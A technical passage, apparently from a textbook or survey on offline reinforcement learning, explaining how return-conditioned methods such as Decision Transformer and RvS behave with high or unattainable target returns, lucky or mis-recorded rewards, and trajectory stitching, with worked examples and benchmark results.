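The RvS network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so it computes a piecewise linear function. If one input keeps growing, the output eventually follows a single straight line, and no data at those values constrains its slope.

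On HalfCheetah, a target of 40 works out to just under 5 points of reward per step, and the expert's return to about 12. Suppose that in some state the network raises the torque on one joint from 0.3 to 0.5 as the target goes from 4 to 5 per step. If the torque keeps rising at that rate, it reaches 1.9 at a target of 12 per step, but the simulator allows at most 1. When this happens at several joints at once, the robot may push at full strength in a combination that no logged controller used. Diffusion planners can fail in a similar way when guidance pushes a plan too hard towards high returns.

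Decision Transformer's input layer limits this effect. It multiplies the return $R$ by a learned vector $w$, adds a second vector $b$ and normalises the result. As $R$ grows, $b$ matters less and less:

$$\text{norm}(wR + b) \to \text{norm}(w)$$

The token for an enormous target is therefore almost the same as the token for a large one. The Atari version replaces the normalisation with tanh, which also levels off. When state and return share a token, however, a large return can obscure the state.

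This gives a second possible explanation for the joined model's collapse. The original model may not have used the return, as Nguyen and colleagues suspected, or its return signal may have stopped growing. A sweep can help distinguish the two. A model that doesn't use the return has a flat curve even below the dataset maximum, whereas one whose return signal stops growing can track low targets and level off only at high ones.

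Some models fall back on the behaviour policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a navigation task where no logged trajectory from the start reached the goal, although other trajectories reached it from a point further on. A successful return was therefore out-of-distribution at the start. RvS imitated the behaviour policy until it reached the later point, where the data included the target return, and then went to the goal. It did almost as well as dynamic programming. RvS failed when Brandfonbrener and colleagues added logged trajectories that left the start in another direction, because its earlier success had depended on the behaviour policy happening to lead to the later point.

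A return-conditioned model may fail to extend even a simple trend in the data to an unseen return. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this in an environment with one state and a reward of $1 - a^2$ for action $a$. The best action is 0, but the data contained only actions with an absolute value above 0.5, so every logged reward was below 0.75. A small network fitted the reward function well, and methods that followed its gradient could choose better actions than those in the data. Decision Transformer had little ability to do so.

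### Cases where high targets seemed to work

The 2021 Decision Transformer paper reported more hopeful results. Chen and colleagues varied the target return on four Atari games and the medium-replay locomotion datasets, and found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. The two matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Seaquest, the model could respond to targets above the highest return in the dataset, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that it can sometimes extrapolate.

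Decision Transformer's target for Seaquest was 1,450, about five times the implied dataset maximum of roughly 290. The model scored 1,129 on average, nearly four times that maximum. But plain behaviour cloning with the same network scored 969 without a target. On Qbert, the target of 2,500 implies a dataset maximum of about 500. Decision Transformer scored 2,216 and behaviour cloning scored 2,464. So high scores in both games did not depend on requesting a high return.

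It is odd for a policy that only copies its data to score several times the best logged return. The score and the logged return may be on different scales. The DQN agent that produced the logs learned from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so if the log stored clipped rewards, the logged returns would be lower than the game scores. Whatever the cause, the Seaquest result is weak evidence that a high target makes a model outperform its data.

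Better evidence comes from a diffusion world model, which predicts several future states at once given a return. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that on the nine locomotion datasets, the most successful targets were usually above the highest return in the data. Predictions of future states were also generally more accurate with these targets. So targets beyond the data can help, at least in a model that predicts states instead of choosing actions directly. Without testing a range of targets, it is hard to know whether a particular model will benefit.

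### What a model loses by ignoring the target

A model that ignores the target return cannot collapse when the target is too high, but it also cannot produce mediocre behaviour on request. A flat curve of achieved return against target return is therefore a failure in applications such as Tanaka and colleagues' example of a game opponent that should match each player's skill.

Yang and Zhang measure steerability by the typical distance between the curve and the diagonal. With $n$ targets, their alignment error is

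$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\text{achieved}_j - \text{target}_j\right)^2}$$

where both quantities are normalised scores. Decision Transformer's error on HalfCheetah medium was 29.2. For comparison, suppose that the sweep covers targets from 0 to 100. A policy that always scored 42.5 would have an error of about 30. One that tracked perfectly up to 42.5 and then stayed there would have an error of about 25. Decision Transformer's result is close to that of a policy that ignores the target completely, and Yang and Zhang describe its curve on HalfCheetah as almost flat.

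Most of the error in this comparison comes from targets that the model could not reach, so even a perfectly steerable model would get a poor value on this measure if its best score was 42.5. The full curve is therefore more informative than the single number.

Chen and colleagues reported a near-perfect match on HalfCheetah, which is hard to reconcile with these results. They used medium-replay data, where returns vary widely. A single half-trained policy generated all the medium data, so its returns hardly vary and a model has little opportunity to learn what the target means. But Decision Transformer's error was also large on medium-replay (30.9), so the dataset explains only part of the disagreement.

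A method can also score higher while following the target return less closely. QT adds a term to Decision Transformer's training that favours actions with high estimated values. In Yang and Zhang's comparison, QT had an average score of 89.8 on the nine datasets and Decision Transformer had 76.2, but QT's average alignment error was also higher, at 34.2 against 21.4. QT tends to produce near-best behaviour whatever the target, which may be fine for someone who only wants the highest score.

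### How an attainable target becomes unattainable

An agent that falls behind keeps a high remaining target, which can become unattainable long before the episode ends. Consider a game of 10 steps worth at most 10 points each. The user asks for 90, and the agent earns 8, 5, 4 and 3 points in the first four steps:

| Steps played | Earned so far | Remaining target | Most still available | Average needed per step |
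|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 82 | 90 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 13 | 77 | 80 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 17 | 73 | 70 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 11.7 |

The target becomes unattainable after the third step. After the fourth, the program conditions the model on a return of 70 points when at most 60 are left. A target of 90 allows the agent to miss 10 points over the whole game, and it has already missed 20. The target may fall outside the training data even earlier, if no logged game recovered from such a poor start.

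How unusual the input is depends on how the method expresses the return. For Decision Transformer, a return-to-go of 70 could occur early in a logged game, so only its combination with the fifth step is new. RvS instead receives the average return needed per step, 11.7, which is higher than any logged game could contain. If the agent keeps earning 3 points per step, this average reaches 55 at the last step. The problem can also compound, because an unfamiliar target may cause a worse action, which earns less and makes the target even harder to reach.

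Lin and colleagues argue that a preset target should be large and also appear in the data, and that a single number chosen at the start cannot adequately do both. A chance event may take the agent to a state from which only low returns are possible, while the target stays high. A lower initial target is more likely to remain achievable after bad luck, but it also sets a lower goal when things go well.

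The remaining target, or return-to-go, can also become too low. In their sweep on Ant, Tanaka and colleagues averaged 100 episodes for each target and found that Decision Transformer's return-to-go fell far below zero for every target. The robot had earned much more than the target, which left the model conditioned on a negative return.

Inputs other than the target can also become unlike the training data. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) describes a test in a simulated maze, in which a separate network predicted the next state. The network's errors on held-out logged data defined a normal range. While Decision Transformer was controlling the agent, the errors rose above this range for long stretches, and more often as the episode went on. Late in an episode, several inputs may therefore differ from those in training, including the target.

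### Why tuned targets flatter a method

With Yang and Zhang's settings, a sweep on Hopper requires about 33 targets and 1,000 episodes for each trained model. Each episode can last 1,000 steps, so the sweep can take up to a million steps, as many as the Hopper medium dataset contains. People who rely on offline learning usually cannot run that many trials.

Many researchers use a simulator to choose the target, as Emmons and colleagues did. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, the choice of target changes RvS's score by 38 points. The published score of 38.0 is for a good target found by trial. A user who has only the log could not run those trials and might score close to zero.

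Choosing the best of several noisy results adds a further bias. Suppose eight targets would all score 70 in the long run, but each measured average has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the eight measurements will be about 77 on average. Running new episodes at the chosen target removes this bias, but the method still has the advantage of having tried eight targets in the simulator.

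Nguyen and colleagues avoided tuning the target by setting it to the expert's return on every dataset. This treats all methods alike, but it assumes that the user knows the expert's return. No single fraction of the dataset's maximum return was always the best target either. In their Walker2d tests, the best target for RvS was the full maximum on medium-replay and medium-expert, but 80% of the maximum on medium.

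The amount of tuning can change which method performs best. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) reanalysed published results according to how many trained policies a user could test in the environment. In one example, CQL was clearly best with the full amount of tuning, but behaviour cloning was best for users who could test no more than four policies.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that many papers tune their settings through unreported trials in the environment, which often makes their scores impossible to compare directly. They propose measuring performance for a stated number of trial episodes:

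1. For each method, fix one range of settings for all datasets, and train policies with settings drawn at random from it.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Simulate a user who has eight of the policies and can run one episode at a time. A standard algorithm chooses which policy to try next, favouring those that look good or that the user has tried only a few times.
4. After each trial, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. Repeat the simulation many times and plot the average against the number of trials.

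For a return-conditioned model, each candidate target can count as a separate policy in this procedure. The resulting curve then shows the method's score with an arbitrary first target, and how many episodes are needed to reach the score in the published table.

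## Checking whether a high return can be delivered

Even without trial episodes, a log provides some evidence about which target returns will work. It shows how often past episodes reached a given return, and it may also show whether actions or luck produced that return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a theorem that uses both to bound how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target.

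### A limit on the shortfall

Suppose that an episode lasts $H$ steps and every reward is between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed $H$. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. From every starting state, the behaviour policy achieves the target return with probability at least $\alpha$. This is the target's return coverage.
2. Each action in each state has one usual outcome, meaning a reward and a next state, and the environment departs from it with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The starting state may still vary at random.
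3. The target falls by each reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call such a target consistent.

The policy's average return then satisfies

$$\text{target} - \text{average return} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

In a fully deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the policy delivers exactly the return the user requested. This follows from the conditioning formula, which at each step multiplies the behaviour policy's probability of an action by the coverage after the action and divides by the coverage before it. With a consistent target and no randomness, the coverage after one action equals the coverage before the next, so these terms cancel throughout the episode. A sequence of actions that earns the target therefore has its original probability divided by $\alpha$, and every other sequence has probability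 zero.

Departures from the usual outcome disturb this cancellation. If they affect a share $\varepsilon$ of all episodes at some step, they can affect up to $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the episodes that reached the target, because only a fraction $\alpha$ of all episodes reached it. The extra $2\varepsilon$ allows for departures while the policy is running. One factor of $H$ counts the steps at which a departure can occur, and the other is the most return an episode can lose.

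| $\varepsilon$ | $\alpha$ | $H$ | Largest possible shortfall under the theorem | Highest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Only the top row is informative, because in the others the limit is larger than any return. For an episode of 1,000 steps and a coverage of one half, the theorem guarantees a shortfall below a tenth of the maximum return only if the environment departs from its usual outcome less than once in 40,000 steps.

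However, the limit describes the worst case, in which a single departure loses the entire return. A walking robot that slips slightly will often recover, so a large value does not prove that the policy will fail. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show only that some problems come close to the limit.

A user can estimate $\alpha$ by counting the logged episodes that started in a similar state and finished with a return near the target. The count has to use a range because rewards on the D4RL robots vary continuously, so hardly any two returns are equal. Estimating $\varepsilon$ is harder because it requires logs that include nearly the same action in nearly the same state more than once.

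### How rare a useful return can be

The theorem describes the ideal policy, which would take unlimited data to learn. With a finite log, low coverage hurts even if nothing is random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the gap between the ideal policy and a trained one by

$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

where $L$ measures how far the trained network's predictions are from the ideal ones, on average over the logged data. $C$ is the largest factor by which the ideal policy visits any state more often than the behaviour policy did. Here $\alpha$ has to hold in every state along the way, and not only at the start. If coverage halves, the prediction error $L$ has to fall to a quarter of its value to keep the same guarantee.

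Coverage can be extremely low for every target return worth requesting. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic example in which an agent first chooses between a good route and a poor one. Each route has one repeatable action that gives a reward, 1 on the good route and 0.5 on the poor one, and another action that ends all further rewards. The behaviour policy picks each route half of the time, then takes the rewarded action with probability 0.1 on the good route and 0.5 on the poor one.

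A return of 3 requires three rewarded actions in a row on the good route, with probability 0.001, or six on the poor route, with probability about 0.016. Even allowing for the chance of stopping at exactly that point, most episodes that returned 3 took the poor route. A model conditioned on a return of 3 is therefore more likely to take the poor route, as it is for every positive target that the poor route can reach. Only a target above $H/2$ makes the good route more likely. The behaviour policy achieves such a return about once in $10^{H/2}$ episodes, which is once in ten billion for $H = 20$.

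A value-based learner can manage with far less data than return conditioning, which needs a logged episode containing the whole sequence of good choices. The rewarded action on the good route occurs in about one episode in 20, so a few hundred episodes include many examples of it giving a reward of 1 and leaving the agent where it can repeat the action. Dynamic programming can work out the value of repeating it from these single steps.

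Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in simulation. They recorded random walks of a point that drifted towards the top right of a plane with a goal region in the middle, then labelled the walks with different rewards. When reward increased smoothly towards the goal, return-conditioned models performed well, though not as well as IQL, a value-based method. When only the goal gave a reward, they had difficulty. In a third version, a ring around the goal gave a reward of −1 per step. Most walks that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. The walks came from the same source in all three versions, so the results differed because of how often a high return marked a walk worth copying.

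### When luck produced the return

A return can be common enough in the log and still be impossible to repeat reliably. Suppose that an episode consists of one action. The safe action always pays 0.9, and the gamble pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If the behaviour policy chooses each half of the time, a typical 100 episodes look like this:

| Return | After the safe action | After the gamble |
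|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 45 |

Every return of 1 came from the gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles. It earns 0.1 on average when it could have earned 0.9. A larger log doesn't change the model's choice because the proportions stay the same.

Making the environment less random does not help either. If the gamble succeeds once in a thousand times and the safe action gives a return of 0.999, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.001, but the coverage of a return of 1 has fallen to 0.0005. The ratio of $\varepsilon$ to coverage is still 2, and the model still chooses the gamble. The theorem requires departures from the usual outcome to be rare compared with the target return, which is impossible when only luck produces that return.

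In this example a target of 0.9 would solve the problem, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a case where no target works. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1; otherwise the return is 0. The behaviour policy chooses the good action only a tenth of the time, so of 100 episodes, about 9 return 1 with the good action and 9 with the bad one. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore picks the two equally often and averages 0.5, whereas always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning on 0 is worse, since about 81 of the 82 episodes that return 0 used the bad action. Cloning only the episodes that return 1 produces the same even split, because filtering by return keeps the lucky episodes too.

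*You Can't Count on Luck* points out that this weakness is hard to see in the usual benchmarks because their simulated robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so. Conversation and driving are much less predictable, partly because the agent cannot observe everything that matters.

### Averaging over luck

A user who suspects that an episode was lucky can look at other episodes in which the agent behaved similarly. If most of them went badly, the high return is a poor estimate of the return to expect from that behaviour. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) introduced ESPER, a method that automates this comparison.

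It rests on a theorem about any label that one might condition on, such as a return or a final state. With unlimited data, a policy can reliably achieve the label exactly when

$$P(s_t \mid \text{past states and actions}) = P(s_t \mid \text{past states and actions, label})$$

In other words, learning the label must not change the odds of what the environment does next. A return of 1 in the gambling example breaks this rule, because the gamble always pays off in the episodes that carry that label. ESPER looks for labels that obey it:

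1. A network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a group. Its training favours groups that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises groups that help to predict the environment's next state.
2. Another network learns the average return of each group, starting from each step.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on the log as usual, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

Without the preference for predicting actions, the method could avoid the penalty completely by putting every trajectory in one group. In the example of the safe action and the gamble, good groups would separate the two actions, with average returns of 0.9 and 0.1. The highest available request is then 0.9, which selects the safe action. The same grouping also works when both actions can win.

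*You Can't Count on Luck* tested ESPER on a small gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the logged games came from a player that always used that column, so it won only if the opponent failed to block it. In a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle game about merging numbered tiles, the agent earned 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The best average return on each task is 1. The scores below are for the best target return found by trial, averaged over three seeds.

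| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for Decision Transformer is uncertain because the paper's table lists 0.80, while its text gives a maximum of 0.2, which means winning 60% of games. ESPER scores higher than either figure. In 2048, a user could also make ESPER win anywhere from 30% to 80% of games by changing the target. Training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them brought ESPER's results closer to the target but made no difference to Decision Transformer, as one would expect if its problem was luck and not a shortage of examples.

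ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and training its two networks against each other is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. It can also group the same logged data in many different ways, so results can vary from run to run.

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) identified two further weaknesses in ESPER. It does not account for randomness in the rewards themselves. It also conditions only on the average return, so two quite different behaviours with the same average get the same label, and the policy mixes them.

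Yang and colleagues' method replaces the return with a vector $z$ that summarises the next 20 steps of a trajectory. Training requires $z$ to contain no information about the coming reward or next state beyond what the past and the current action already provide, so $z$ can describe what the agent will do but not how lucky it will be. To run the policy, the program samples many values of $z$, estimates the average return that follows each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate, so the user never has to specify a return. They proved that if training is free of errors, the policy's average return equals the estimate for the chosen $z$.

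In a test of the two-action example in which both actions can win, with 1,000 logged choices, return conditioning and cloning the winners both still chose the two actions about equally often, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result. On FrozenLake, a grid world in which the agent sometimes slips sideways, Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control when 30% of the actions in the data were random. With 70% random actions, Decision Transformer was little better than plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. So luck does the most damage when the behaviour policy is poor, because fewer of the successes in the log then come from good decisions.

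### Errors in the recorded reward

Mistakes in measuring reward have the same effect as luck. A faulty sensor or a generous human rater can make an ordinary episode look excellent, and requesting a very high return selects such episodes.

Suppose the true values of the logged episodes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each recorded value is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. If an episode has a recorded value of 4, its true value and error add up to 4. Because they have the same distribution, each has an expected value of 2. A true value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a true value of 4 with no error.

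More generally, for normal distributions centred on zero with variances $\sigma_v^2$ for the true value and $\sigma_e^2$ for the error,

$$E[\text{true value} \mid \text{recorded value } m] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, m$$

If the error's standard deviation is half that of the true value, a recorded 4 has an expected true value of 3.2. A model that perfectly copied the episodes recorded as 4 would earn 3.2 on average, compared with 2 in the original case. In both cases, the expected shortfall is proportional to the requested return.

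Rare but large errors are worse. If a fault adds 10 to the recorded return of one episode in a thousand, almost every episode with a recorded return near 10 is faulty, and its expected true return is about 0. A user who requests 10 then gets average behaviour. The result can be even worse if an action causes the fault, such as blocking a camera, because the model learns to take that action when conditioned on a high return.

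Averaging over similar episodes removes errors in the recorded reward that are independent of the agent's behaviour, but not an error that always accompanies a particular action, because the average for that action contains the error too. Dichotomy of Control has the same limitation because its guarantee applies only to the recorded reward. Detecting such an error requires a separate measurement of how well the episodes went.

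### Combining parts of different trajectories

Some returns that no logged episode achieved can be reached only by stitching together parts of different episodes. Value-based learners can do this, but return conditioning generally cannot, even with unlimited data and no randomness.

Suppose two logged episodes pass through the same middle state. The first earned 5 before that state and 1 after it, and the second earned 1 before it and 4 after it. Their returns are 6 and 5, but the first episode's beginning followed by the second's ending would earn 9. If a user requests 6, the model copies the first episode's beginning and earns 5. The remaining target is then 1, so the model copies that episode's poor ending too. If the user requests 9, the target is outside the data from the start.

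Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which every logged episode from the test's starting state returned 0, while episodes that started elsewhere passed through one of the same states and earned 1. At the start, the data cover only a target of 0, and subtracting rewards keeps it at 0, so the policy never collects the reward. Access to history can make the problem worse. Decision Transformer failed completely on the simpler of their navigation tasks, which RvS had solved. Decision Transformer's inputs included the path taken so far, and every logged path that began the same way had continued past the turn the model needed to make.

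Zhou, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) that this limitation is general. Return-conditioned training uses states, actions and returns-to-go, and a model given only the current step cannot recover the individual rewards from these. Two environments with different rewards can therefore produce the same training examples, so any such method must learn the same policy for both and fail in at least one. Zhou and colleagues showed that the resulting shortfall in return can be at least half a point, even if the logged data contains every action in every state. They proved a similar result for Decision Transformer with any length of history, assuming that it responds to an unseen target return by mixing the logged behaviours.

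Their remedy is to generate the missing trajectories:

1. Train one model to predict the next state and reward, and another to imitate the behaviour policy.
2. Starting from a logged initial state, alternate between the two models to produce a complete imagined episode.
3. Keep the episode only if its predicted return is higher than any in the log, and repeat until there are enough.
4. Train a return-conditioned policy on the episodes kept.

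Stitching happens in the second step. When an imagined episode reaches a state that several logged episodes shared, the imitation model may follow any of their continuations. In a maze where the best logged return was 71.8, the method averaged 91.5, compared with 57.2 for Decision Transformer and 54.0 for cloning the best 10% of episodes. MOPO, a value-based method that also uses a learned model of the environment, averaged 77.9, but its results varied greatly between seeds.

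Zhou and colleagues also tested three robot-arm tasks in which each logged episode contained only half of the job, such as opening a drawer or taking an object out of it. Their method succeeded in 48% to 68% of attempts and Decision Transformer in none. On the task where their method reached 68%, imitation that didn't use returns reached 61%, so the gain from selecting good episodes was small. The gain was much larger on a task of picking up an object and placing it in a tray, where success rose from 7% to 48%.

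Imagined episodes are easier to produce than real ones, but a good combination may still be rare. In the example with the two routes, a perfect model that imitated the behaviour policy would have to generate about as many episodes to produce a good combination as a real log would have to record. Keeping only the episodes with the highest predicted returns also favours those in which the model made an optimistic mistake, just as requesting a high return favours episodes with errors in their recorded reward. In random environments, this selection also favours lucky outcomes, and Zhou and colleagues leave that case open.

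Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, achieve stitching without generating new data. At every state, their method, R²CSL, requests the highest return-to-go that the log contains from that state, instead of subtracting each reward received from the previous target. In the example with two episodes, it requests 6 at the start and earns 5, then requests 4 at the middle state and earns 4, for a total of 9. Liu and colleagues proved that this never does worse than the best consistent target from the log. Chen and colleagues also generated a new return-to-go at each step in their 2021 graph experiment, in which Decision Transformer combined parts of different walks.

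R²CSL can still miss a good route that begins badly. Suppose that a third episode earned 3, reached some new state and then earned nothing, while a fourth episode passed through that state and went on to earn 10. The best return logged from the start is still 6, so the method never tries the route worth 13. Liu and colleagues therefore add a version that works backwards through the log and relabels each step:

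$$\text{new label} = \text{reward} + \max(\text{best earlier label at the next state},\ \text{new label of the next step})$$

The third episode's return at the start changes from 3 to 13, and the method now conditions on a return of 13. After $H-1$ passes in a deterministic environment, the policy is as good as any that uses only logged actions. The calculation is very close to dynamic programming, though Liu and colleagues present the method as a natural extension of return conditioning.

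In the experiments, the version without repeated relabelling mostly made the target easier to choose. When Liu and colleagues gave RvS fixed targets at 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from the random policy's return to the expert's, it averaged between 54.5 and 58.2 over the nine locomotion datasets. Their method averaged 66.9 with the same kind of network, not far below the 71.7 that Emmons and colleagues got by tuning the target for each task. With a transformer the improvement was smaller, from 74.7 to 76.4.

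Stitching over long distances remained difficult. On one medium-sized AntMaze dataset, Decision Transformer scored 0 and R²CSL with a transformer scored at most 3.4. Evidently, a proof about ideal policies does not ensure that a network can find and follow a long chain of partial routes. Adding a learned value function to R²CSL's training raised its score to about 50, and QT, which also uses a learned value function, scored 59.3.

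The methods for stitching also conflict with the methods for handling luck. ESPER averages over the outcomes of similar behaviour, while R²CSL takes the best outcome logged from each state. Given the choice between the safe action and the gamble, R²CSL would request a return of 1 and gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy their method aims for can be arbitrarily bad in random environments. A value function handles both stitching and luck because it averages over what the environment might do and takes a maximum only over the agent's choices.

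### Which data favour return conditioning

Value-based learning is an alternative, but its own requirements are hard to meet with neural networks. The network must be able to represent the correct values, and also the result of applying an update to any other values it can represent. The second requirement is called Bellman completeness. Zhou and colleagues constructed deterministic problems in which a value network needs more units as the number of states grows, while a return-conditioned network of fixed size can represent the best policy. Enlarging a value network does not necessarily solve the problem, and training failures often have no obvious symptom.

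Bhargava and colleagues compared Decision Transformer, CQL and plain behaviour cloning on several kinds of data, with five seeds per result. Besides D4RL, they used Robomimic, a set of tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. The D4RL rows below give normalised scores, and the others give success rates in per cent.

| Data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots, reward at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
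| D4RL robots, whole return at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated, frequent rewards | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated, sparse rewards | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, one skilled person | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Robot arm, people of mixed skill | 72.2 | 26.5 | 79.6 |
| Robot arm, the least skilled people | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |

Return conditioning did best on machine-generated data of mixed quality, particularly with delayed rewards, while plain cloning did best on human demonstrations, even those from the least skilled people. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the human datasets, of 200 to 300 demonstrations, were good enough to imitate but too small for a sequence model. The return may also have carried little information in these datasets, since the reward came only at the end and the demonstrations differed mainly in how long they took.

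The advantage with delayed rewards does not hold over the filtered cloning that Omori and colleagues tested, so it makes sense to try filtered cloning first on such data.

The amount and quality of data also matter. When Bhargava and colleagues trained on the highest-return trajectories with rewards at every step, CQL reached its best score with about 5% of the dataset, while Decision Transformer needed about 20%. On the lowest-return part of the medium-replay data, Decision Transformer learned faster. When they added an equal amount of random behaviour to several datasets, both methods' scores fell by less than 10% on average, but CQL failed almost completely on one robot-arm task and nearly doubled its score on another.

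Decision Transformer can outperform value-based methods when the dataset is very small, reversing the usual order. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests with a simulated hand that turns a pen, it did better than both value-based methods on a dataset of only 25 human trajectories. The value-based methods improved on a dataset of 5,000 expert trajectories, and they did far better than Decision Transformer on AntMaze, which requires stitching.

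There is less evidence about randomness. Bhargava and colleagues added random disturbances to the actions of trained policies. With moderate disturbances and medium-expert training data, all three methods got worse by similar amounts. With stronger disturbances and medium-replay data, CQL was the most robust. But the training data contained none of this added randomness, so the test measured how well the policies cope with disturbances, not whether they had learned to credit actions for lucky outcomes. The games in *You Can't Count on Luck* do test that, and the comparison with value learning was mixed. CQL beat Decision Transformer at 2048, but the paper's two figures for Connect Four conflict, so it is unclear which method was better there.

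## Setting an attainable target and training for bad ones

Even when users know how often past episodes reached each return, they still have to choose which return to request. The simplest choices are the return of a known expert and the highest return in the log.

An expert's return is a consistent target across datasets, which suits benchmark comparisons. But the user has to know it, and it may be far from any return in the log. On HalfCheetah medium, the expert's return is two and a half times the target that worked best for RvS. The dataset maximum requires only the log, and at least one episode achieved it. However, perhaps only one episode in a log of 1,000 reaches it, and the highest return is especially likely to be partly due to luck or a recording error.

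Both targets are fixed at the start, and subtracting rewards does not lower them enough if the episode goes badly. A third option is to predict which returns are still likely from the present state and choose a new target at every step. Suppose the best episode in a Hopper log earned 3,000. The robot has earned 500 when it stumbles into a state from which logged episodes earned at most another 900:

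| Rule for choosing the target | Request at the start | Request after the stumble |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's return | 3,234 | 2,734 |
| Dataset maximum | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Highest return logged from the present state | 3,000 | 900 |

After the stumble, the log contains examples of only the last request. Making such a request requires a model that predicts returns as well as actions.

### Tilting predictions towards high returns

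Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one transformer to play 41 Atari games, using logs of agents that ranged from beginners to experts. The model predicts the return-to-go, so no one has to set a target by hand for each game. Each step of its input contains the game screen, return-to-go, action and reward, in that order. Decision Transformer puts the return before the state, but placing it after the screen lets the model predict a return from what is happening in the game, and then an action from that return. The model rounds returns to whole numbers from −20 to 100 and gives each a probability.

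These probabilities reflect everything the logged agents did, including a lot of poor play. Before choosing a target, the program therefore multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the return:

$$P_{\text{tilted}}(R) \propto P_{\text{model}}(R)\, \exp\!\left(\kappa\, \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

Here $R_{\text{low}}$ is −20, $R_{\text{high}}$ is 100 and $\kappa$ is 10. At each step, the program draws a return from the tilted distribution, then an action conditioned on that return. The formula has the same form as the one Kumar and colleagues derived in 2019, but it applies to the returns predicted from the present situation rather than those of the whole dataset.

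Suppose the model predicts three possible returns, which are 0, 0.5 and 1 after scaling:

| Scaled return | Model's probability | After tilting by $e^{3R}$ | After tilting by $e^{10R}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 24.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 39.7% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 35.6% | 96.7% |

With $e^{10R}$, the three products are 0.70, 37.1 and 1,101, so the top return gets about 97% of the total probability. With the gentler tilt, it gets only about 36%. A return with zero probability stays at zero however large $\kappa$ is, so an ideal model would never produce a target return that is impossible under the logged data.

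The tilt also reduces the harm from lucky returns. In the earlier choice between a safe 0.9 and a gamble that pays 1 a tenth of the time, a behaviour policy that picks each equally often gets a return of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0.9 with probability 0.5. If the target is sampled from this distribution tilted by $e^{10R}$, it is 1 about 21% of the time and 0.9 almost all the rest, and the agent earns about 0.73 on average. It would average only 0.1 if the target were always 1. A larger $\kappa$ would make the agent gamble more often.

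Lee and colleagues scaled each game's score so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%, then averaged the scores from the middle half of the games. The model reached 126%, compared with 101% for its training data. It beat a transformer that cloned the same data in 31 of the 41 games. On Asterix, for example, it scored 14,706 to the clone's 5,163, but on BankHeist it scored 5 to the clone's 63. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model only once, but they trained a smaller version with five seeds, and its aggregate score varied by only about 5 percentage points.

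Cloning only the best 10% of the trajectories worked better than cloning all of them, but a return-conditioned model of the same size, trained on all the data, did better still. This result favors return conditioning more strongly than the locomotion results did, perhaps because a model that has to learn 41 games benefits more from the poor trajectories.

The choice of $\kappa$ may not matter much. In another version, Lee and colleagues drew 128 returns from the model's predictions and requested the highest, which worked about as well. A return with a probability of 5% will almost certainly appear among 128 draws, but one with a probability of 0.01% will appear in only about one in 80 such sets of draws.

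### Correcting the predictions with each game's log

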